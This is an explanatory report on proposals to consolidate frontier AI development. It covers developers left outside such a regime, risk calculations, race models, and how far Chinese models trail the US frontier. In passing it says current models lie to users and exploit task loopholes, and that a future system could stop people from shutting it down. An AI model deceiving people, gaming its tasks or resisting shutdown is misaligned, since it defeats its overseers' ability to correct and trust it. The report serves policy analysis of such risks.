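# Frontier AI development outside a consolidation regime: foreign, covert and illicit developers

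## What is consolidation of frontier AI, and who would stay outside it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Some researchers fear that one of these efforts could cause an irreversible disaster, and that the danger grows with the number of separate developers. This fear has led to proposals for consolidation, which means reducing the number of separate frontier developers in a country or alliance, by merging them into one project or by law. A consolidation regime binds only the developers under its authority. Anyone else who builds frontier AI is an outside developer, or outsider, and the value of consolidation depends heavily on what outsiders can do.

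### What building frontier AI takes

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers adjust them step by step until the model performs well on an enormous number of examples. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and modify it. Some developers publish their models' weights. These models are called open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall them.

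Training takes algorithms, data, skilled people and compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI. Frontier development needs thousands of specialized chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the race toward superhuman AI. Researchers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty. Few firms can supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML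 makes. Proposals to restrict frontier AI therefore tend to start with chips.

Algorithms are the methods used to train a model. As they improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. Data is the text, code and other material from which a model learns. Much of it comes from the public internet, so it is probably the hardest input to deny to anyone. Skilled people are scarcer. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the research that advances the frontier.

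### Why a failed attempt might be impossible to correct

When something like a bridge fails, engineers usually find out why and build the next one better. The worry about advanced AI is that learning from failure stops working at some level of capability, because a system that turned out badly could prevent people from shutting it down or repairing it.

Scher and colleagues base this worry on how developers make AI. Training sets a model's weights, and nobody can read most of what the weights encode, so developers can't simply write a chosen goal into a model. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. So far people have been able to recover from such failures. They argue that the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that recovery is no longer possible, and that developers would then have to succeed without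 having practiced on such systems. Building or deploying such a system is a critical attempt.

The claims about present models rest on observation, but the claim about future models is a forecast on which experts disagree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

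Fewer developers could mean fewer critical attempts, each of which adds its own chance of disaster. It could also let developers take more care with each attempt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes part of the risk to several companies treating one another as competitors, within and across borders. A developer with no close rival could pause for a few months to test a system without losing its place.

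Consolidation doesn't guarantee either benefit. A merged project could still train many dangerous systems one after another, and its internal teams could race each other. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that rivals also do some good, since they scrutinize each other's products and may compete to look responsible.

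### Three forms of consolidation

**A single US project.** The US government would bring the country's leading developers into one effort, or license only one of them. Forethought describes much the same arrangement as a "Western" project, which would pool the available compute, work closely with Washington and probably have government-grade security. Forethought's note tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do net harm because it would concentrate so much power.

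People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that these nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. State control also has supporters who have no interest in winning a race. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to letting oligarchs control a technology this dangerous. Nationalization differs from consolidation, however, because a government could own five laboratories and leave them competing with one another.

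In **an allied project**, several friendly governments would develop frontier AI together and forbid all other frontier training in their territory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a concrete version but warns that many of its specifics are surely wrong. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization that governments founded in 1964. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply.

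The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The proposed consolidation would bring advanced AI sooner, in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses later.

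Countries that stayed out would receive cheap access to the project's models, AI-related trade and a share of the equity if they agreed to stop frontier training. If they carried on, they would lose that trade. China could apply to join, but the proposal leaves it off the list of founders on the presumption that Washington would refuse.

**A coalition led by the United States and China.** The draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 would put the two leading AI powers under the same rules. It would stop frontier training instead of pooling it, so the intended number of frontier developers is zero. A joint global project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that such a project would need possibly unprecedented coordination and could grow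 powerful relative to any single member state.

The United States and China would form the draft's Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body beneath it would track chips, inspect facilities and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues hope for worldwide membership and expect that the two countries together could attract nearly every other state, with sanctions on reluctant states. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could promise to follow the terms without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

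The main limits are set in FLOP and H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the quantity of AI chips that matches the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code and data; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
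| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared facility, open to inspection, with an entry in a register |

These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the level at which the ban begins. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave room for better algorithms. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because the same ceiling would otherwise permit more capable models every year.

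Each government would have 120 days to find the large chip clusters in its territory and register their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The draft calls this step "chip consolidation," which refers to where the hardware is, not how many developers exist. Owners could keep their chips, and those who had to move a small cluster into a larger data center could still use it remotely.

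### Where matters stand in December 2026

No regime of any of these three kinds exists. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for theirs was missing. The closest thing in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

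The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

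In early December the six companies accepted deadlines of December 31 for forming the internal teams and hiring auditors, and January 31, 2027 for putting minimum internal standards in place. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Accord may improve how each company checks itself, but it does not merge developers or cap training. It also does not cover the whole American industry, since Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

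### Four kinds of outsider

Who counts as an outsider depends on the regime. Chinese companies would be outside a single US project, and outside an allied one unless China joined. Under the MIRI draft, they would be inside from the first day, and the concern would instead be countries that had not signed and members that cheated.

**Open rival states** develop frontier AI openly and accept no limits from the regime. A large state has nearly everything it needs: data centers, trained researchers, public money and the freedom to recruit. It may lack the best chips, because much of the supply chain runs through the United States and its partners. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, the next closest developer might need a couple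 of years. Both are rough estimates of the time to reach the existing frontier, not to a critical attempt.

**Covert state programs** are frontier AI projects that a government hides from other states or from inspectors. They have state funding, intelligence services and the power to punish leaks, but they cannot buy, build or hire openly, and larger sites are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Frontier work takes thousands of chips, so a covert program would be close to the size at which detection becomes doubtful. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that large secret facilities probably did not exist yet.

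**Exempt military projects** operate with the regime's permission. Such a project would have lawful chips, a defense budget and staff with security clearances. Other governments may know that it exists but have no right to inspect it, so fewer people would be in a position to notice a dangerous fault. The MIRI draft lists only civilian exceptions, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Governments negotiating a real treaty might well ask for military ones too.

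**Illicit or relocated private developers** either break the rules at home or move to a country that has not adopted them. They have know-how and open-weight models to start from. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using the many whose weights are already public. A developer who relocates also gains legal cover but needs chips in the new country, and export controls may block those chips.

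Illicit developers mainly lack scale. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. This limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold in three years, and the same sixteen chips could achieve in about four weeks what now takes them two years.

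## How do the attempts left outside add to the total risk?

The simplest way to see what outsiders do to a consolidation regime is to treat every critical attempt as a separate gamble. Suppose that attempt *i* ends in irreversible disaster with probability pᵢ, and so turns out all right with probability 1 − pᵢ. The world has to get through every attempt. If the attempts are independent, the catastrophe probability is therefore:

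P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The same formula applies to attempts inside and outside the regime, so an attempt at a secret site adds as much risk as an equally careless one at a licensed company.

People often illustrate the same idea with an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball.

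Arguments for consolidation use Bostrom's urn, but each ball stands for a single AI system rather than a kind of technology. Each developer draws separately, so fewer developers means fewer chances of drawing a black ball. Fewer draws help only if some systems would turn out well and others badly. If advanced AI as such were a black ball in Bostrom's sense, the first project to build it would be enough to cause disaster, and cutting ten developers to one would at best delay the draw.

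### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example of how the formula behaves, suppose ten developers each make one critical attempt with a 5% chance of disaster. The chance that all ten avoid disaster is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 40%.

A government now merges six of the ten into one project. With less competition, the project can test more, and its risk is 2%. The other four stay outside at 5% each. The total risk becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.95⁴, or about 20%. If all ten had joined, it would have been 2%. Consolidation lowers the total risk by 20 percentage points instead of a possible 38, so the four outsiders cancel about half of the possible reduction.

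Most of the improvement comes from having fewer attempts. The total would fall to 23% even if the merged project were no more careful than its members had been, and to 18.5% if it were perfectly safe. Making the merged project safer than already assumed could therefore remove less than two more points, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the attempts outside it.

The gain could also shrink or disappear. If each outsider's risk rose from 5% to about 11.6%, the total would return to 40%, the same as without consolidation. If the merged project made five attempts instead of one, each with a 2% risk, the total would be 26%.

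### What changes when the assumptions fail

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Frontier developers use similar designs, train on similar data and hire from one another, so a flaw that ruins one project could ruin them all. In the extreme case, each project's entire 5% risk comes from a flaw that either all of them have or none has. Ten attempts then carry no more risk than one, and merging developers helps only if the merged project finds a fix. If outsiders never learned of the fix, the total risk would stay at 5%, so publishing it would do more good than any further merger. If about half of each developer's risk were shared, ten attempts would carry a total risk of about 25%, compared with 40% if the risks were independent.

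Similarity may also change how developers behave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms that decide when to deploy a risky system. In the model, a race to deploy too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more correlated. Firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, but they would probably do so less for critical attempts, whose failures leave little opportunity to learn.

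Some outsiders will never make a critical attempt, so the formula should use each outsider's chance of making one multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong. If each of the four outsiders had only a one-in-four chance of making an attempt, the total risk would be about 7%, and consolidation would achieve about seven-eighths of the possible reduction.

Outsiders may also be more careless than insiders. A covert program can't easily ask independent experts to check its work, and a developer who has fallen behind has a reason to cut corners. Researchers have tested the second idea with simple games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version in which two companies choose each round between safe development, which costs money and moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps but adds to their risk of a setback. The race ends at a hidden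 time, after nine rounds on average, and the leader takes the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind than when ahead.

The direction of that result is worrying, but the result can't show whether a trailing state would run a risk of 6% or 12%, and the example depends on that difference. Also, a player who gambles and loses in these games harms no one else, whereas a failed critical attempt would harm everyone.

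The total risk changes most if we drop the formula's assumption that a safe system does nothing to prevent a later disaster caused by someone else. Suppose instead that a safe system ends the danger, perhaps by helping its owners find and stop unsafe projects. Then only the first critical attempt matters. The total risk is 2% if the merged project makes that attempt, however many outsiders are behind it, and 5% if an outsider does. A regime in this situation should care more about the length of its lead than the number of its rivals.

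A stronger version of this assumption reverses the argument for consolidation. If several systems arrive at about the same time and one safe system can hold all the others in check, disaster requires every attempt to fail, so its probability is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If each attempt had a 90% chance of failure, a single project would carry a 90% risk of disaster, while ten independent projects would carry about 35%.

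The disagreement is about whether defense is easier than attack. Pessimists argue that people are easy to kill and easy to threaten, so an unsafe system could prevail over a safe one with similar resources. Optimists reply that one responsible developer could change the situation earlier by sharing a working safety method or producing convincing evidence that other systems are dangerous. Sharing the method would require a company to give its competitors a valuable secret. The evidence would help only if those competitors or their governments acted on it, which developers outside the regime are the least likely to do.

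### Does competition make each attempt riskier?

The calculation above uses a fixed number for each developer's risk. In race models, developers choose how much risk to take, so researchers can use these models to study whether additional developers lead everyone to take less care.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides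 the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The reasoning is simplest when no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team reduces its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. It also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. As the number of teams grows, each team is less likely to win, so the risk added by its own lower safety matters less to it, and it reduces safety further.

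Applying their formulas to two and five teams, with enmity at 0.5, gives these disaster probabilities:

| What each team knows | Skill matters less (μ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters more (μ = 5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

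More teams usually mean more danger, especially where skill matters less. The exception is the case with μ = 5 in which teams know only their own capability. In that case, the most capable team always wins and only weak teams take risks, so adding teams makes the winner less likely to be weak and reckless. Information increases the danger, and the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number.

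The model supports the claim that more developers mean more risk, but for a different reason than the urn does. Only the winner's AI matters, so there is one critical attempt however many teams take part. The losers affect the outcome only by putting pressure on the winner. When capabilities are public, all that pressure comes from the runner-up. The winner chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at full safety, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives even odds of disaster and a lead of 0.5 removes the risk. Merging several American companies would therefore not reduce the risk in this model if the closest rival were Chinese and the merger did not extend the lead.

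A pledge to share profits can also relieve the pressure without removing any teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which every developer pledges to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a developer, which has the same effect as lower enmity, so the winner takes more care.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes less demanding assumptions about how developers decide. In its evolutionary model, developers copy strategies that have worked well for others. Safe developers pay a cost in every round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and advance at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

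When the final prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*, the probability that developers who cut corners lose their winnings. If everyone cuts corners, they finish *s* times faster, so safety is better for the group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Imitation leads developers to safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets. If cutting corners raises speed by half, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where the group would do better with safety but unsafe behavior spreads anyway.

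Adding teams raises the upper threshold until the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappears. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race. The worry about outsiders is similar, since a single developer beyond the reach of the rules can be enough to make caution unprofitable for the rest. However, the result depends on the prize being near, because safe strategies come to dominate when it is far away.

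Han and colleagues' conclusions about welfare are much less useful for critical attempts. Their model includes only the racers' payoffs, so if cutting corners raises speed by half, universal recklessness is the better outcome in the model whenever the chance of a setback is below a third. In the basic version, a setback also harms only the developer who took the risk. They find that sharing the harm among the racers doesn't change the results when the prize is near, but this version still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

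Economists have recently reached similar results by other methods. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect that reaching the goal will leave them worse off. Adding a developer can still help in some circumstances, if it is a cautious public project.

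Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the probability of catastrophe changes with the number of racing companies. With three companies it is 75%, a figure Gan takes from another group's scenario and treats as the upper end of a range. It is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. In this version, an additional company adds no danger of its own at a given pace, so the whole increase comes from harder racing. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each company adds its own fixed hazard. Each company may then race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises with every addition from one company to five.

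### What evidence has to supply

The direction of the effect is mostly the same across these models, but its size depends partly on how many outsiders could make a critical attempt. In the illustrative calculation, going from four outsiders to one would lower the total risk from 20% to 7%. The size also depends on how far behind the outsiders are, which affects whether they ever reach a critical attempt and, if a first success ends the danger, whether they reach it before that success.

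There is especially little evidence on how careful outsiders would be. In the example, consolidation loses all its value if their risk slightly more than doubles, and experts disagree by far more than that about the danger of AI in general. The estimates Gan collects range from 5% to 75%, though they are for related but not identical outcomes.

Outsiders' response to the regime may be the hardest thing to predict, because it can change all the other quantities. Gan considers what happens if one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for the three together. Its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three would lower it to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves 27% of the possible reduction. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might even speed up. Fudenberg and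 Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study an arrangement in which the follower always races while the leader sometimes pauses.

Real states may behave differently from the firms in these models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. If consolidation caused even a moderate reaction, with two more outsiders and each outsider's risk rising from 5% to 8%, the total in the example would be back at about 40%.

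## How closely have Chinese developers followed the US frontier?

Chinese companies would be the strongest developers outside a single US or allied project. Their best models have trailed the best American ones since 2023. For most of the past two years the gap has been between four and nine months, although by some published measures it has been a few weeks.

### How a score becomes a lag

A lag is the number of months between the frontier reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. Measuring a lag requires a common scale. Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are poor scales because strong models soon get nearly everything right on the old ones, and few models have been tested on all of the new ones.

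Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

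A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise above that point. Epoch fits all these numbers together to match every recorded score as closely as possible. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that with this approach, nobody has to choose the weight of each benchmark by hand, and a model can skip some tests and still receive a score. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the US company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

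How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is rising. According to Epoch AI, it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before that, it rose by 6 points a year. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, at 162.5. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 157.3. The gap of about 5 points equals 4.4 months at the current rate, but would have equaled ten months at the earlier rate. A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink even if the gap in points stays the same, because the frontier is rising faster.

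Comparing release dates gives a similar estimate. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and its score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. The frontier therefore passed Kimi K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which makes the lag uncertain by about two months either way.

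For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch calculated how much earlier an American model had reached the score of the best Chinese model at the time, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched the 14-month-old GPT-4.

Epoch AI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The results apply fairly well to China, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The average lag between January and May 2026 was four months. This is probably a low estimate, because the test was lenient. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average score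 gap over the same period was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### The record from 2022 to December 2026

When the United States introduced its first controls on advanced chip exports in October 2022, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead, according to Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* The table below lists the main controls alongside the main Chinese releases. The May 2024 lag is Epoch's own figure. The other lags come from matching each Chinese model to the most recent American frontier model that it beat or came within one point of, using scores as of September 2026.

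| Date | US control or Chinese release | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on Nvidia's best AI chips | |
| October 2023 | Extension to the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | |
| May 2024 | First Chinese model level with GPT-4 | 14 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, another Nvidia chip for China; Washington relented that summer | |
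| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6.7 months |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 | |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.3 months |
| November 2026 | License requirement for large-scale Chinese use of US chips in overseas data centers | |

Chinese developers had closed most of their original gap with the US frontier by January 2025, but they have not caught up. DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and US technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. American companies then improved their reasoning models faster than any Chinese developer did. By the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's new flagship, V4 Pro, was about as far behind the frontier as Chinese models had been on average since 2023.

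Kimi K3 narrowed the gap somewhat after Chinese developers had fallen further behind. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that it has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot says makes it the largest open model in the world, and that it topped a public ranking for building web pages. Chow wrote that same month that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

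The Chinese releases since then have stood out more for price and efficiency than for size. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Early outside tests cited in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in capability. An October update moved the model closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*. In late November Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. Z.ai says the model performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

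The number of capable Chinese companies has also grown, and the previous section's calculations depend on that number as much as on the lag. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three frontier champions while China has a changing group of dozens of strong developers. Epoch's scores support a more modest version of this claim. In September 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within about 2 points of one another, or less than two months of progress at the frontier's pace, and Z.ai's best was roughly three months further back. If Moonshot disappeared, the Chinese lag would hardly change. A US project would therefore face at least three Chinese outsiders, unless Beijing merged them.

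### Why other measures give different answers

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and a simpler method related to Epoch's. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine use unpublished questions.

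| Benchmark | Unpublished questions? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | No | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | No | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (research and olympiad problems) | No | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Yes | 78% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 scored equally well on FrontierScience's science problems and ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28 points lower on the puzzles. The usual explanation is that developers tune their models toward tests they can see, and Epoch thinks makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. But only two of the tests are unpublished, so DeepSeek's model may instead be weaker at puzzles and long programming tasks.

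CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and Epoch's estimate of four months are mostly consistent. Epoch's scores put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old, and CAISI also named GPT-5 as its nearest match. Epoch's four-month figure is for the best open-weight model on each date, which in late April was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rather than DeepSeek's model. Epoch also used its lenient test for that figure.

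**Preference votes** produce much smaller gaps. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they like better. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7% in Arena's ratings, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, described the two countries as close to parity.

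Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. The 2.7% gap is about 40 points on Claude's rating of 1,503, which implies that voters would prefer Claude's answer to the Chinese model's about 56% of the time. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions that both models can answer, so they may never see the difference on harder work.

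Other percentages in the news have a similar weakness, because they depend heavily on how hard the tests are. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Suppose that two models have the ECI scores of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 and take three benchmarks, each with an invented slope of 0.2. Both would score above 99% on a benchmark of difficulty 130, but the stronger model would lead by 11 percentage points at difficulty 150 and by 25 at difficulty 160. A gap can therefore shrink for months only because the tests have become too easy.

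The measured lag depends on the **choice of benchmarks**, even for a single model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 with results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agent tasks, which have many steps that a model carries out by itself. None tested cyberattacks or serious mathematics. On a popular index from Artificial Analysis, which gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, scaling01 calculates a lag of only a month and a half. But on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

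For consolidation, the skills that could make a system dangerous matter more than web design. US and British government testers ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, models had to exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

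The testers call these results preliminary, and Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

**Unreleased models** make all these lags uncertain, because outsiders can only test what companies release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, which Kimi K3 had not reached five months later. American companies may also spend longer on safety tests before a release, which scaling01 guesses could add another month to the true gap. It is reassuring that the leader's true lead is larger than published estimates, but worrying that nobody outside the company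 can examine the most capable systems, which are also the likeliest to become critical attempts.

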